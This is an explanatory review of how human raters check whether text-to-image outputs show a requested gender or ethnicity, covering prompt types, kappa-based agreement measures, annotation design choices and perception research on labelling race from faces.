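# Do generated images show the gender and ethnicity they were asked to show? Human checks of demographic attributes in text-to-image outputs

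## What it means for a generated image to show a stated gender or ethnicity

A text-to-image model is a machine-learning model that generates pictures from written descriptions, called prompts. People make about 4 billion images a week with one company's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). A generated picture of a person almost always shows an apparent gender and skin colour, whether or not the prompt mentioned either. Researchers who work with these models therefore often have to ask whether a prompt for a man, or for a Black woman, produces a picture of one.

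Most of the generators in the research literature use diffusion. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design. A text encoder turns the prompt into a long list of numbers. A second network starts from random noise and removes it step by step, using the numbers to steer each step towards a picture that fits the words. To save computation, this network works on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder then expands into pixels. Errors can enter at any of these stages. The encoder may associate "doctor" closely with men, the denoising network tends to exaggerate whatever was most common in its training pictures, and the compression can lose details of faces and skin tones that were rare in those pictures. Some newer products work differently. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes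 the image generator inside ChatGPT as autoregressive, meaning that it produces its output piece by piece, with each piece depending on the ones before.

### Neutral and explicit prompts

A neutral prompt, such as "a nurse", leaves the person's gender and ethnicity open, while an explicit prompt, such as "a male nurse", specifies such an attribute. The two kinds of prompt test different things, even when they differ by only one word.

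A neutral prompt does not specify a gender or ethnicity, so no single picture can be marked as wrong. A researcher can only describe or object to the generator's default, which is whatever it tends to draw in response. Defaults can be very strong. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, gave two commercial generators four neutral prompts, 400 times each. An automatic classifier labelled 93.7% of the people from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image as women, 70.6% of those from OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 as men, and more than 96% of the whole set as white. With small changes of wording, the share of people labelled as men in the OpenAI model's images ranged from 99.2% for "a human being" to 27.5% for "someone".

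An explicit prompt has a right answer. If a generator returns 100 images for "a male nurse" and viewers see a man in 92 of them, the rendering rate is 92%, and the other eight images are rendering failures. This prompt is counter-stereotypical, meaning that it asks for the opposite of a common stereotype about the role. It is a harder test than "a female nurse", because a generator that draws nurses as women by default would get that prompt right even if it ignored the word "female". A high rendering rate for stereotypical prompts is therefore weak evidence that the generator follows the words at all.

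Companies have published more about neutral prompts, which leave demographics unstated, than about explicit ones, which specify them. In its 2025 card, OpenAI reported that 79% of the individuals its new generator drew for prompts such as "a doctor" were male, compared with 86% for its predecessor, DALL·E 3. The card's bias evaluations cover only neutral prompts. For explicit prompts, the card states an expectation that the model should follow the user even where the result is historically inaccurate. OpenAI's more recent *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) has tables on sexual, violent, hateful and political imagery but no figures on demographic representation for either kind of prompt.

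### What the prompt intended, what the image contains, what a viewer sees

The intended attribute of an image comes from the person who wrote the prompt. For the prompt "a male nurse", the intended attribute is male, even if a chat assistant rewrites the prompt before the image model receives it, as ChatGPT did for DALL·E 3.

An image contains only visible features, such as a jaw of a certain width, short or long hair, perhaps stubble, or a blue tunic. These features sometimes contradict each other. Smith and colleagues cite a case in which a generator produced white torsos with Black limbs. Other images show very little of the person, because the figure has turned away or an object hides the face. *A Friendly Face* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi, 2023), which labelled portraits from three 2022 generators, included a "no information" answer for such cases. At least one annotator chose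 it for gender on 6% of the images from Midjourney and from Stable Diffusion, and on none from DALL·E 2. Portrait prompts nearly guarantee a visible face, so viewers would presumably have less information about a figure in a wider scene, such as a nurse at the far end of a ward.

The perceived attribute is the group that a viewer, either a human or a program, assigns to the person based on appearance alone.

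In principle, a researcher could ask the person in a photograph how they identify and compare the answer with the label, but nobody posed for a generated image. Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues write in *Stable Bias* (2023) that the fictive humans in these images "have no inherent gender or ethnicity", though they do have features that viewers read as social markers. In *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), Wan, Subramonian and colleagues similarly point out that "gender" in the 36 papers they reviewed can only mean perceived presentation and roles, since nothing else can be measured from an image.

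Relying on the prompt to settle which gender or ethnicity an image shows may be acceptable for an illustration with a caption, but it fails for research because the people and programs that later look at the image do not receive the prompt. If the prompt asks for a male nurse but everyone who sees the image sees a woman, they will react to the nurse as a woman. So a check has to ask viewers what they see and compare their answers with the request. When the viewers are people, this procedure is called human verification.

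This is harder for ethnicity than for gender. Suppose the prompt is "a Latino nurse" and three viewers label the result white. The generator may have ignored the word "Latino", or the picture may show a plausible Latino man, since people who call themselves Latino differ widely in appearance and many look white to strangers. Luccioni and colleagues argue that appearance cannot determine identities of this kind. Fraser and colleagues avoided racial categories and asked annotators only whether the skin was lighter, darker or in between, which is easier to defend but doesn't establish whether the image shows the requested ethnicity. A low rendering rate for an ethnic group can therefore mean that the generator failed or that the group has no look that viewers reliably recognise, and the rate alone is not enough to tell which.

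### Who needs the check

Two kinds of research depend on knowing what generated people look like. One is the output audit, which measures which groups a generator draws. These audits have grown very large. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) used 3,217 gender-neutral prompts and five models, and kept 2,293,295 images after filtering. Audits of this size rely on software for the labels because there are too many images for people to check. Balestri also used a classifier, on 3,200 images, and treats its labels as consistent proxies, not as ground truth.

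Some audits also use explicit prompts as a reference. To avoid assigning anyone a gender or an ethnicity, Luccioni and colleagues generated 2,040 images from 68 prompts that combined gender and ethnicity words, sorted the images by visual similarity into 24 clusters, and checked which clusters the pictures of 146 professions fell into. This is an ingenious way to do without labels, but it still needs the explicit prompts to have worked, at least roughly, because the clusters are interpreted using the prompts that produced their images. If the generator had drawn much the same face for several of the ethnicity words, the clusters could not have separated those groups. Any output audit that sorts pictures by prompt will count a picture as showing the requested gender or ethnicity even when the generator failed to show it.

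The other use is in benchmarks that test a different AI system, often a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and answers in text. A researcher might generate a male nurse and a female nurse in the same ward, show each image to the VLM, ask how competent the person seems, and compare the answers. Generated images can keep the scene nearly constant while changing the person, which is hard to do with photographs. The comparison is valid only if the images show the intended difference. If the nurse meant to be male looks like a woman, the researcher is comparing two images of women but will report any difference in the answers as a difference between the sexes.

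### Agreement between raters

A check by one viewer is only as good as that viewer, so studies usually employ several and report how far they agree. The simplest measure is raw agreement, written $p_o$: the share of images on which two raters give the same label. Its weakness is that raters agree fairly often by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random, in the same proportions as their actual labels. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that.

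Suppose raters A and B label the same 100 pictures of nurses. Both say "man" for 45 and both say "woman" for another 45. They disagree on the remaining ten: A says "man" and B says "woman" for five, and the reverse for the other five. Raw agreement is 90%. Each rater said "man" half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

Kappa is lower if most of the pictures show men, even when raw agreement is still 90%. Suppose both raters say "man" for 86 pictures and "woman" for four, and again split on ten. Each rater now says "man" 91 times, so chance agreement rises to 0.91² + 0.09² ≈ 0.836, and kappa drops to (0.90 − 0.836)/(1 − 0.836) ≈ 0.39. Landis and Koch proposed a popular scale for interpreting kappa in 1977, but offered no evidence for its cut-offs. On that scale, agreement is "substantial" in the balanced set and only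 "fair" in the lopsided one.

| Both say "man" | Only A says "man" | Only B says "man" | Both say "woman" | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| 86 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 90% | 83.6% | 0.39 |
| 90 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 |

Statisticians have long known about this effect, and it occurs in real data. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives the example of two examiners who agreed on 53 of 60 eyes. Kappa was 0.18 when 52 of the 53 agreements were "yes", and 0.77 when the same number of agreements was evenly balanced between "yes" and "no". *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* reports a negative kappa, like the one in the table's bottom row, for a table of the same shape, where the raters agreed often but only ever on one of the two labels. According to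 *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the effect may arise because one category really is that common in the material or because a rater leans towards one answer.

Kappa can be misleading for explicit prompts. If nearly every picture generated from "a male nurse" looks like a man, as it should, one category dominates and kappa falls sharply. The bottom row of the table can be read as such a set. Each rater sees a man in 95 of 100 pictures, so the rendering rate is 95% by either rater's count, but kappa is slightly negative. If 100 pictures from "a female nurse" with the mirror-image result are added, the pooled kappa is 0.80, even though the raters make mistakes at the same rate. A kappa from this kind of study therefore means little unless readers know which pictures went into it, and raw agreement is useful alongside it.

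Studies with more than two raters often use Fleiss' kappa, which has the same form. Here $p_o$ is the share of rater pairs who agree on an image, averaged over all images. If two of three raters say "man" and the third says "woman", one pair in three agrees. Chance agreement comes from the pooled proportions of all the labels. Adding raters does not solve the problem of the dominant category. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* points out that this problem affects every measure of the kappa type.

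Kappa measures how well raters agree with each other and doesn't take the prompt into account, so it can be perfect even when many pictures don't show what was requested. Suppose a generator makes 50 pictures from "a male nurse" and 50 from "a female nurse", but draws women in 40 of the "male nurse" pictures and all of the "female nurse" ones. Two careful raters could agree on all 100 pictures, ten men and 90 women, for a kappa of 1. The rendering rate for male nurses would still be only 20%. To measure whether the generator drew what was requested, researchers have to compare the raters' labels with the prompts.

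### Kinds of evidence

Few studies measure both the rendering rate and the reliability of the labels. Annotation studies, where people label generated pictures, mostly report agreement. Fraser and colleagues' kappas range from 0.54 to 0.92, depending on the generator and the attribute. Perception experiments vary the face or the viewer and can show how much a label depends on who is looking. Comparisons of automatic and human labels help readers judge whether to trust an audit of two million images. Controlled prompt tests measure the rendering rate most directly, because the researcher knows the request and checks the picture against it. Observations of released products are closer to what ordinary users get, but hidden prompt rewriting makes it hard to tell which component failed. Some benchmark builders have checked their own pictures, but their results may not apply far beyond those pictures.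 Researchers can also use statistical theory to calculate how a given error rate affects a bias score, without examining any pictures.

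## How annotators label generated people and how far they agree

To find out what viewers see in generated images, a researcher has to pick the images, recruit raters, word a question, decide which answers to allow, and combine several people's answers into one label. Each of these choices can change the reported figures, so a kappa or a rendering rate is hard to interpret without knowing what was chosen.

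### Picking the images and the raters

Naik and Nushi (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, ran a fairly typical study with crowd workers. They gave DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion v1 neutral prompts about occupations and personality traits, and kept the first 50 images per prompt in which software detected a human. They dropped some prompts entirely because "a truck driver" tended to produce trucks, cameras hid photographers' faces, and "a tax collector" produced caricatures. They also dropped all personality traits for Stable Diffusion, because more than half of the images for some traits contained no human.

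Fraser and colleagues screened their portraits too. If DALL·E 2 returned a drawing or a black-and-white picture, they reran the prompt until they got a colour photograph. For the other two generators, they added the name of a Kodak film stock to the prompt because the pictures were otherwise too painterly or lacked the colour needed to judge skin tone.

Screening is reasonable if the aim is to describe the people a generator draws, but it inflates the rendering rate when it discards failures, such as an empty truck generated for a prompt that asked for a female truck driver. Screening also makes the images easier to label, so raters may agree less on unscreened ones.

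Sometimes the sample is deliberately unrepresentative. Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026), in *SoS*, studied prompts such as "a photo of a German person" in 14 languages to see whether generators follow the culture named in the prompt or the language it is written in. To check the automatic score they devised for this against human judgement, they picked 50 groups of nine images that covered the score's whole range. These 450 images are a good test of the score, but they can't be used to estimate how often the generators draw the requested culture, because extreme cases are probably more common in the sample than in ordinary output.

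Naik and Nushi paid three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label each image, and excluded workers who had done badly in a pilot. Fraser and colleagues labelled the images themselves. They describe themselves as three women in their 30s and 40s with lighter to medium skin, educated at Western universities but brought up in different parts of the world. Holtermann and colleagues recruited three men aged 26 to 30, with Chinese, German and Indian backgrounds. All these panels are small, and three people from similar social circles may agree with each other more often than the pictures' eventual viewers would.

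### Open labelling and confirmation

Researchers can ask annotators an open question about which group the person appears to belong to, or a confirmation question that names the group, such as "Does this image show a Black woman?" Confirmation questions will usually produce a higher rendering rate from the same pictures, although they are quicker and look like a more direct test of the prompt.

Suppose a generator makes 100 pictures from the prompt "a Latina nurse". In 50 of them nearly everyone would see a Latina woman, in 10 nearly no one would, and the women in the other 40 could pass for Latina, white or Middle Eastern. If raters answer an open question, they might label 15 of those 40 as Latina, for a rendering rate of 65%. If they are asked "Is this a Latina woman?", the same raters could fairly answer yes for all 40, and the rate would be 90%. The rates differ because raters answering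 the confirmation question judge whether the picture is compatible with the label, while those answering the open question give the label that comes to mind.

Knowing the prompt can raise the rate further. A rater who has just read "Latina nurse" will probably look for features that fit, such as dark hair, and give less weight to those that don't. If most of the pictures in a batch are correct, the rater also learns that "yes" is usually the right answer. The bias should be strongest for ambiguous pictures and almost absent for obvious mistakes, such as a bearded man for "a woman". Raters who all lean towards "yes" may also agree more often, so a high kappa does not rule out this bias.

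Naik and Nushi used open questions. Workers first answered whether the image contained any humans, including cartoons, and then ticked boxes for the genders they saw (female, male or unclear). Workers stopped there if the humans were cartoons. Otherwise they also chose from four age groups and seven race groups, again with an "unclear" box. They could tick several boxes per question, so the labels describe the whole image, not each person in it. If someone ticks female, male, Black and white, the picture may show a Black woman with a white man or a white woman with a Black man. This hardly matters for a portrait of one nurse, but when a prompt gives two people different attributes, the labels can't be used to check whether each person has the right ones.

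The workers also had 37 labelled example photographs from FairFace, a collection of 108,501 photographs with race, gender and age labels. Raters learn from examples like these where to draw the line between, say, East Asian and Southeast Asian. This should raise agreement, but some of that agreement reflects a shared convention that viewers who haven't seen the examples may not follow.

Fraser and colleagues instead asked annotators to decide whether the person "would likely be perceived as" female, male or neutral, and to answer quickly from a first impression. This wording suits a study of perceived attributes because annotators predict what other viewers would see rather than decide what the person "really" is. For skin colour, the instructions gave a Scandinavian person as the reference point for light skin, a Filipino person for medium and an African person for dark. These reference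 points relied on ethnicity, even though the study had avoided racial categories.

The annotators had also written the hypotheses, such as the prediction that words for low status would produce people with darker skin. The instructions do not mention the prompts, but an annotator who recognised or guessed the prompt behind a picture would have known the expected answer.

In *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora*, Sun, Saxon and colleagues (2026) showed raters the prompt. They were studying which genders and races OpenAI's video generator Sora associates with various jobs and awards, and they used a survey of 30 videos to check their automatic measure. Raters first judged whether each video showed a recognisable person and matched the prompt, then labelled gender and race. The prompts, such as "A librarian eating lunch", named neither attribute, so the raters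 were not confirming a requested one. But someone who has just read "librarian" may expect a woman, which would bias the label towards the stereotype the study was trying to measure. Asking about gender and race before showing the prompt would have avoided this problem without adding any work.

Raters for *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) were told even more. They read a stereotype, decided whether it was a real one in society, and then scored three images from 0 to 5 for how strongly each reflected it. Raters probably have to be told a particular stereotype to rate it, but their scores don't show what they would have noticed on their own.

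Holtermann and colleagues found a good compromise by having raters choose among five cultures for each image: the one named in the prompt, one that matched the prompt's language, and three picked at random. Raters weren't told which culture the prompt had named, and they couldn't simply say yes to everything. The same format would work well for measuring rendering rates if the alternatives were chosen carefully. The study did not control how similar the options were. One sample item offered Arabic, Senegalese, Algerian, Afghan and South Sudanese, and an Algerian is much harder to pick out from that list than from a list of Finnish, Korean and Peruvian.

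None of these studies compares raters who saw the prompt with raters who did not, so we can't tell from them how much seeing the prompt sways raters in practice. Flathers, Smith and colleagues (2026) come closest to acknowledging the problem in *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models*. They gave OpenAI's newer generator Sora 2 the single word "Depression" 100 times, half through the consumer app and half through the developer interface. The two coders could tell which route a video came from, and the authors warn that expectations may have affected the coding.

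### Unclear cases and split votes

Raters need a way to say that they can't tell. Naik and Nushi offered "unclear", and Sun and colleagues offered "Other" and "Can't answer". Fraser and colleagues separated people who could pass for either gender from people whose gender is impossible to judge, for example because the face is out of sight. Both would count as rendering failures for the prompt "a male nurse", but a different camera angle might fix a hidden face and wouldn't help with an androgynous one.

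In *Effect of Gender Fair Job Description on Generative AI Images*, Böckling, Marquenie and Siegert (2025) labelled the people in 420 pictures of occupational groups as male, female or unknown. Half the pictures came from DALL·E 3 and half from the open model FLUX.1. People were hard to label when they wore surgical masks or space helmets, were seen from behind or, occasionally, had a mixture of typically male and female features, which the authors attributed to generation errors. Such cases were rare, and the worst set of pictures contained six unknowns among 92 people.

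Holtermann and colleagues gave raters no "unclear" option and told them to choose a culture even if they were unsure or the picture showed a landscape or an animal. Forced guesses tend to lower agreement. Offering an "unclear" option tends to raise it if researchers later remove the images marked unclear, because the remaining images are easier to label.

Naik and Nushi combined the three workers' answers by taking any label that at least two of them had chosen. Three raters always produce a majority when there are only two possible answers, but with seven race groups and an "unclear" option, all three can give different answers. When that happened, Naik and Nushi classed the label as unclear and dropped the image.

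Fraser and colleagues instead averaged the annotators' labels, coding darker skin as +1 and in-between as 0. An image that two annotators called darker and one called in-between scored 0.67, whereas a majority vote would have recorded it as darker. Averages preserve disagreement between annotators and work well for comparing groups of pictures, such as all those made from "poor" and all those made from "wealthy". They are harder to use for single pictures. A gender score of zero might mean that all three annotators saw an androgynous face, or that one saw a man, one a woman and one neither. Calculating a rendering rate also requires choosing a cut-off above which a picture counts as showing a man.

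Flathers and colleagues based their whole analysis on one coder's labels and used the other's only to measure reliability. They did not merge the two sets because there were too many individual codes to resolve one by one.

*Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 images of five occupations from five generators. Four annotators labelled the images independently, then settled their disagreements through discussion. The paper also says that "at least two annotators" reviewed each image, so it is unclear whether all four labelled every one. Discussion helps catch slips, such as an overlooked beard. It is less useful when a face is truly ambiguous, because the group may adopt the view of its most persuasive member, and people who see the image without hearing the discussion may not share that view.

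Agreement is informative only if researchers calculate it before the annotators discuss their labels, because the discussion should resolve any disagreements. The kappas that Raza and colleagues report are well below 1, so they almost certainly come from the independent labels.

### What dropping disputed images does to the rate

Suppose that raters see the requested group in $m$ images and a different group in $f$ images, and can't agree on the remaining $d$. The researcher can leave out the disputed images or count them as failures:

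$$r_{\text{dropped}} = \frac{m}{m+f} \qquad\qquad r_{\text{counted}} = \frac{m}{m+f+d}$$

If three annotators label 100 pictures made from "a Middle Eastern teacher", the result might be 60 matches, 20 mismatches and 20 pictures on which all three chose different groups. The match rate is then 75% if the disputed pictures are dropped and 60% if they are counted as failures. Dropping them doesn't skew the rate only if the requested group is as visible in them as in the other pictures, which is unlikely because annotators usually disagree when clear signs are missing. For an explicit prompt, 60% is the better figure, because a picture doesn't reliably show the requested group if no two of three viewers agree on the person's group.

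Neutral prompts don't ask for a particular group, so there is no success rate to inflate, but dropping images that raters disagree on can still distort the measured share of each group. For example, both human and automatic labellers have trouble with the Latino category. If raters often disagree about people who look Latino, more of those images will be dropped, and the generator will seem to draw fewer Latino people than it does. Naik and Nushi's human labels, which cover only neutral prompts, carry this risk.

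Some published figures are detailed enough to show how leaving out these unclear cases changes the results. Naik and Nushi report that, of 50 Stable Diffusion images for the prompt "person", 66% showed women and 28% showed men. The other three images counted as neither, and without them the share of women would be 70% (33 of 47). Böckling and colleagues included their six unknowns when they calculated that 53% of the people in one set were women. They left the six out of their significance test, as the number of people in that test shows. Leaving them out raises the share of women to 57%.

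Fraser and colleagues applied a stricter rule than a majority vote. They removed an image from the analysis if any of the three annotators found no visible cue to an attribute. For age, this rule removed 11% of the Stable Diffusion portraits.

The effect can be much larger in small samples. Raza and colleagues' annotators could label people as Latino or Middle Eastern, but the published race percentages cover only Asian, Black and white people, rescaled to add up to 100%. Each percentage is supposed to be based on ten images. For nurses generated by FLUX.1 after a request for diversity, the table gives 17% Asian and 83% white. With ten images or fewer, only one and five out of six give those percentages, so four of the ten images must have been left out. Raza and colleagues explain the exclusion and give low numbers as the reason. But a reader who sees only the table would conclude that the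 request for diversity produced almost only white nurses, when up to four in ten may have belonged to other groups. Reporting disputed and rare labels in a separate column would solve this.

### How far raters agree

The table below gives agreement figures for gender and for ethnicity or a similar attribute. All are kappas except Böckling and colleagues' figure, which is an intraclass correlation. An intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the images rather than between the raters. Like kappa, it has a maximum of 1, but the two aren't directly comparable.

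| Study | Raters | Material | Gender | Ethnicity or similar | Split votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraser and colleagues | 3 | 408 images from each of three generators | 0.75–0.92 (4 options) | Skin colour: 0.54–0.64 (4 options) | Averaged |
| Raza and colleagues | 4 | About 500 images | 0.82 (male, female; "ambiguous" in the appendix) | Race: 0.74 (3 groups in the results, more in the labelling) | Discussed after independent labelling |
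| Flathers and colleagues | 2 | 100 videos | 1.00; raw agreement 100% (4 options) | Race or ethnicity: 0.53; raw agreement 68% (free answers, merged into 6 groups) | One coder's labels used |
| Holtermann and colleagues | 3 | 450 images | – | Culture: 0.551 (5 options per image) | Majority |
| Sun and colleagues | 3 | 30 videos | 1.00 (with "Other" and "Can't answer") | Race: 0.83 (with "Other" and "Can't answer") | Majority |
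| Böckling and colleagues | 3 | 420 images | About 0.93, intraclass correlation (3 options) | – | – |

Annotators agree more on gender than on ethnicity when the two are compared within a study, which is the fairest test because the raters and pictures are the same. Four of the studies allow this, and Fraser and colleagues report each generator separately, which makes six comparisons. Gender has the higher kappa in all six, but the gap ranges from 0.08 in Raza and colleagues' study to 0.47 in the Sora 2 videos.

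Part of the variation comes from the categories. Raza and colleagues, who found the smallest gap, write that they merged race into three broad groups partly to improve reliability. If the kappa refers to the merged groups, their annotators could disagree about whether someone looked East Asian or South Asian without lowering the kappa. Fraser and colleagues measured skin colour, which is narrower than ethnicity but has no natural boundaries. They attribute the lower agreement to this continuous range and to varying light in the pictures.

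The Sora 2 study has the clearest evidence that ethnicity is inherently hard to label. The two coders agreed on race or ethnicity in only 68% of cases, even after the researchers merged synonyms such as "Hispanic" and "Latina". The researchers suggest that many of the generated people looked biracial or ethnically ambiguous, and they excluded race from their analysis. They kept age, although its kappa was only 0.38.

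That decision was sensible, though it looks inconsistent. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the agreement expected by chance, which was about 32% for race and 82% for age. The coders agreed on 89% of the ages, and kappa for age was low mostly because nearly all the people looked between 20 and 30. The coders disagreed on race in about a third of cases.

A similar imbalance appears in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026). In its test of gender bias, two annotators agreed on 95.6% of the labels, but their kappa was only 0.776. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 80%. If the annotators chose between two labels, one of the labels was used roughly nine times in ten.

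Sun and colleagues' agreement figures are less certain because their sample was small. Their 30 videos covered six roles, four linked to a gender and four to a race, so each kappa may be based on 20 videos or fewer. Annotators who agreed perfectly on 20 videos could still disagree occasionally in a larger set.

Overall agreement in Holtermann and colleagues' study was 0.551, but it varied by answer. Agreement between pairs of raters was 0.61 to 0.77 for the culture named in the prompt, 0.54 to 0.69 for the culture of the prompt's language, and only 0.25 to 0.38 for the three random alternatives. The raters agreed fairly well when a picture resembled one of the two cultures that could have shaped it, but when they saw neither, they were mostly guessing and chose different answers.

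Agreement is lower still for some graded judgements. In *CulturalFrames* (2025), people from several countries rated how well images matched prompts about their cultures, and Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.179 to 0.406 depending on the country. *IMPLICIT-Bench* measured agreement among its twelve raters with Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa and works with rating scales. Alpha was 0.65 for gender stereotypes, again the highest of any category, and 0.37 for disability stereotypes. These raters judged how strong a match was rather than assigning a group, so the results do not show that confirmation questions lower agreement.

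High agreement can also come from an easier task. For *ContextBias* (2026), three annotators answered 23 questions about each set of ten images, counting how many showed a given attribute. Fleiss' kappa was 0.89 for all attributes together. But two annotators can both count seven men without agreeing on which seven, so this kappa doesn't measure how reliably people label a single image.

Agreement also depends on the generator. With the same annotators and instructions, Fraser and colleagues found a kappa for gender of 0.92 for DALL·E 2 and 0.75 for Stable Diffusion, whose pictures looked less photographic. That difference is as large as the gap between agreement on gender and agreement on race in Sun and colleagues' survey. Böckling and colleagues attribute their high agreement mainly to stereotyped images, in which DALL·E 3 gave women long hair, skirts and high heels, and gave men beards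 and suits. Annotators disagreed more often about images from FLUX.1, which showed more varied people.

The near-perfect agreement on gender partly reflects how conventionally the generators drew men and women. Most of the images in these studies came from prompts that did not specify gender or ethnicity, so the generators could default to the most familiar types. Prompts for a male nurse or a female bricklayer may produce people who look less conventional, and raters may agree less often about their gender.

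## What perception research says about reading gender and ethnicity from a face

Annotators who follow the same instructions can label the same face differently. They use more than the face to judge race, and they draw the boundaries between groups in different places. Psychologists and sociologists have studied this with photographs and computer-made faces. Most of this work concerns race, and annotators of generated images also disagree more about race than about gender.

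### Clothes and words around the face

Freeman, Penner and colleagues (2011), in *Looking the Part*, tested whether high-status or low-status clothes change the race that viewers see. They morphed each of 16 computer-generated faces into 13 versions, ranging from typically white to typically Black, and added either business clothes or a janitor's uniform. In one experiment, 34 undergraduates, most of them white, pressed a key to sort each face as white or Black as quickly as they could. In another, 21 students answered with a mouse, which recorded the path of the hand.

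The janitor's uniform made "Black" a slightly more likely answer, and business clothes did the same for "white". Clothing changed the log-odds of answering "Black" by 0.18 in the first experiment and 0.26 in the second, while moving from the whitest to the Blackest version of a face changed them by 13.47 and 18.05. Those extremes are 12 steps apart, so clothing had about a sixth of the effect of a single step. Students called the middle face Black 60–70% of the time, and for that face the effect of clothing works out to roughly four to six percentage points.

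Clothing mattered more for ambiguous faces, though the evidence for this was borderline in the second experiment. Mouse movements also showed an influence that the answers alone did not. When students called a face in a janitor's uniform white, their hand tended to curve slightly towards "Black" on the way to that answer.

An effect of this size could distort a comparison between occupations. Suppose a generator draws the same racially ambiguous faces for "a Black executive" and "a Black janitor". Viewers would probably label fewer of the executives Black, so the rendering rate for the counter-stereotypical prompt would be a few points lower. A larger gap would be harder to explain by this effect, at least when the clothes suggest race only through status.

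Tskhay and Rule (2015) found that verbal labels also changed the point at which viewers separated one racial group from another. This supports the worry that raters who read the prompt first will see the attributes it specifies, although we can't tell from the experiments how large the effect would be for generated images.

### Who is looking

For real people, researchers can compare viewers' labels with how the people describe themselves. *Shades of Race* (Feliciano, 2016) did this with photos of 4,676 people from the dating site Match.com who identified as white, Black, Latino or a combination that included one of these. The coders were 29 undergraduates at a university in Southern California, and at least seven of them judged each person. On average, coders' labels matched self-identification 97% of the time for people who identified only as Black, 92% for only white and about 80% for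 only Latino. When coders didn't label someone in the Latino-only group as Latino, they mostly chose white or Black. People who identified as both white and Latino were harder to classify. At least 60% of coders agreed on "Latino" for 48% of them and on "white" for 22%, and the rest fell into a mixed or ambiguous category.

These figures give a rough baseline for generated images. If a generator drew Latino people who looked exactly like the Latino daters, coders like these would still apply the label only about 80% of the time. A rendering rate of 80% for "a Latino man" might therefore not reflect any failure by the generator, whereas 80% for "a Black man" would suggest a problem. The baseline is specific to American students and to photos that people had chosen to present themselves, but using it is still better than assuming that every group could reach 100%.

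Feliciano also estimated how labels depend on who the coders are. The predicted probability of the label "white" rose from 0.18 with only male coders to 0.34 with only female ones, while "Latino" fell from 0.45 to 0.20. The all-male figures are extrapolations, because only five coders were men and at least seven coders labelled each person. As the share of Black coders rose from zero to 60%, the predicted probability of an ambiguous or mixed result rose from 0.08 to 0.19, but this estimate was also based on very few people. Coders showed no clear sign of favouring their own group. The study is good evidence that the composition of a panel can affect labels, but only weak evidence of the size of the effect.

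### Skin tone as a substitute for race

Some researchers record skin tone instead of race because it seems more objective. In *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023) tested how consistently people use the ten-point Monk Skin Tone scale. They took 1,515 photos of 19 people in varied poses and lighting, and collected 25 ratings per photo, five from trained annotators in each of India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana.

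Annotators within each country agreed very well, with intraclass correlations, calculated for each person photographed, of 0.86 to 0.94. But ratings differed systematically between countries. In a smaller study with five professional photographers from India and five from the United States, the Indian photographers tended to place one person, "Subject 14", at points 3 to 5 on the scale, while the Americans chose 5 to 7. The two groups differed significantly on only three images. Across all countries combined, the median rating was within one point of the scale creator's own for 18 of the 19 people.

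High agreement within a panel doesn't mean that a panel from another region would give the same ratings. Schumann and colleagues recommend at least two annotators from each of five regions, particularly for difficult images.

Medium brown skin fits a request for "South Asian", "Latina", "Middle Eastern" and several other groups, however precisely raters measure it. According to Dixon and Telles (2017), how skin colour relates to race also differs widely between societies, and in much of Latin America people describe each other mainly by colour.

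Feliciano's coders relied heavily on skin colour. Dark skin raised the probability of the label "Black" by 76 percentage points compared with light skin. But the coders also used other features. For people with light skin, full lips and braided or kinky hair, the predicted probability of a mixed or "other" label was 0.74. The figures for colour may be somewhat circular, because the same coders rated both race and skin tone, and a coder who had decided that a person was Black may have rated their skin as darker. *Measuring Apparent Race and Ethnicity with Applications to the Study of Discrimination*, a University of Michigan project description, calls the skin tone scale they used, Massey-Martin, unreliable.

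Generated images add another difficulty because a generator may light or colour men and women differently as a matter of style. Balestri suspected this after looking through the images in the audit of Google's and OpenAI's generators, and warned that measured differences in skin tone between men and women may not reflect pigmentation alone.

### The same label for different groups

Annotators may also disagree because they use a category differently. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, compared four face datasets that all had categories for Black, white, East Asian and South Asian people. They trained an image classifier on each dataset, assuming it would learn the rules its annotators had followed, and then gave all four classifiers the same faces. Agreement among the classifiers, measured by average Fleiss' kappa, was 0.78 for faces labelled Black, 0.73 for Asian, 0.645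 for South Asian and 0.615 for white.

Khan and Fu tested whether classifiers trained on different datasets disagreed because each dataset was too small to cover such large groups. They split each dataset into three and trained a classifier on each part. In most cases, classifiers trained on thirds of the same dataset agreed with each other more than classifiers trained on different whole datasets, which suggests that the datasets define the categories differently.

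They also collected 298 faces from eight ethnic groups. Kappa was 0.96 for Korean faces, 0.94 for Icelandic and 0.89 for Gambian, but only 0.58 for Ethiopian, 0.47 for Filipino and 0.35 for Balochi, a people from the west of South Asia. The usual kappa would be low when nearly all the faces in a set receive the same label, so these figures probably use a different estimate of chance agreement. They are useful for ranking the groups but not for comparison with kappas between human annotators. The samples were very small, and the classifiers are now old.

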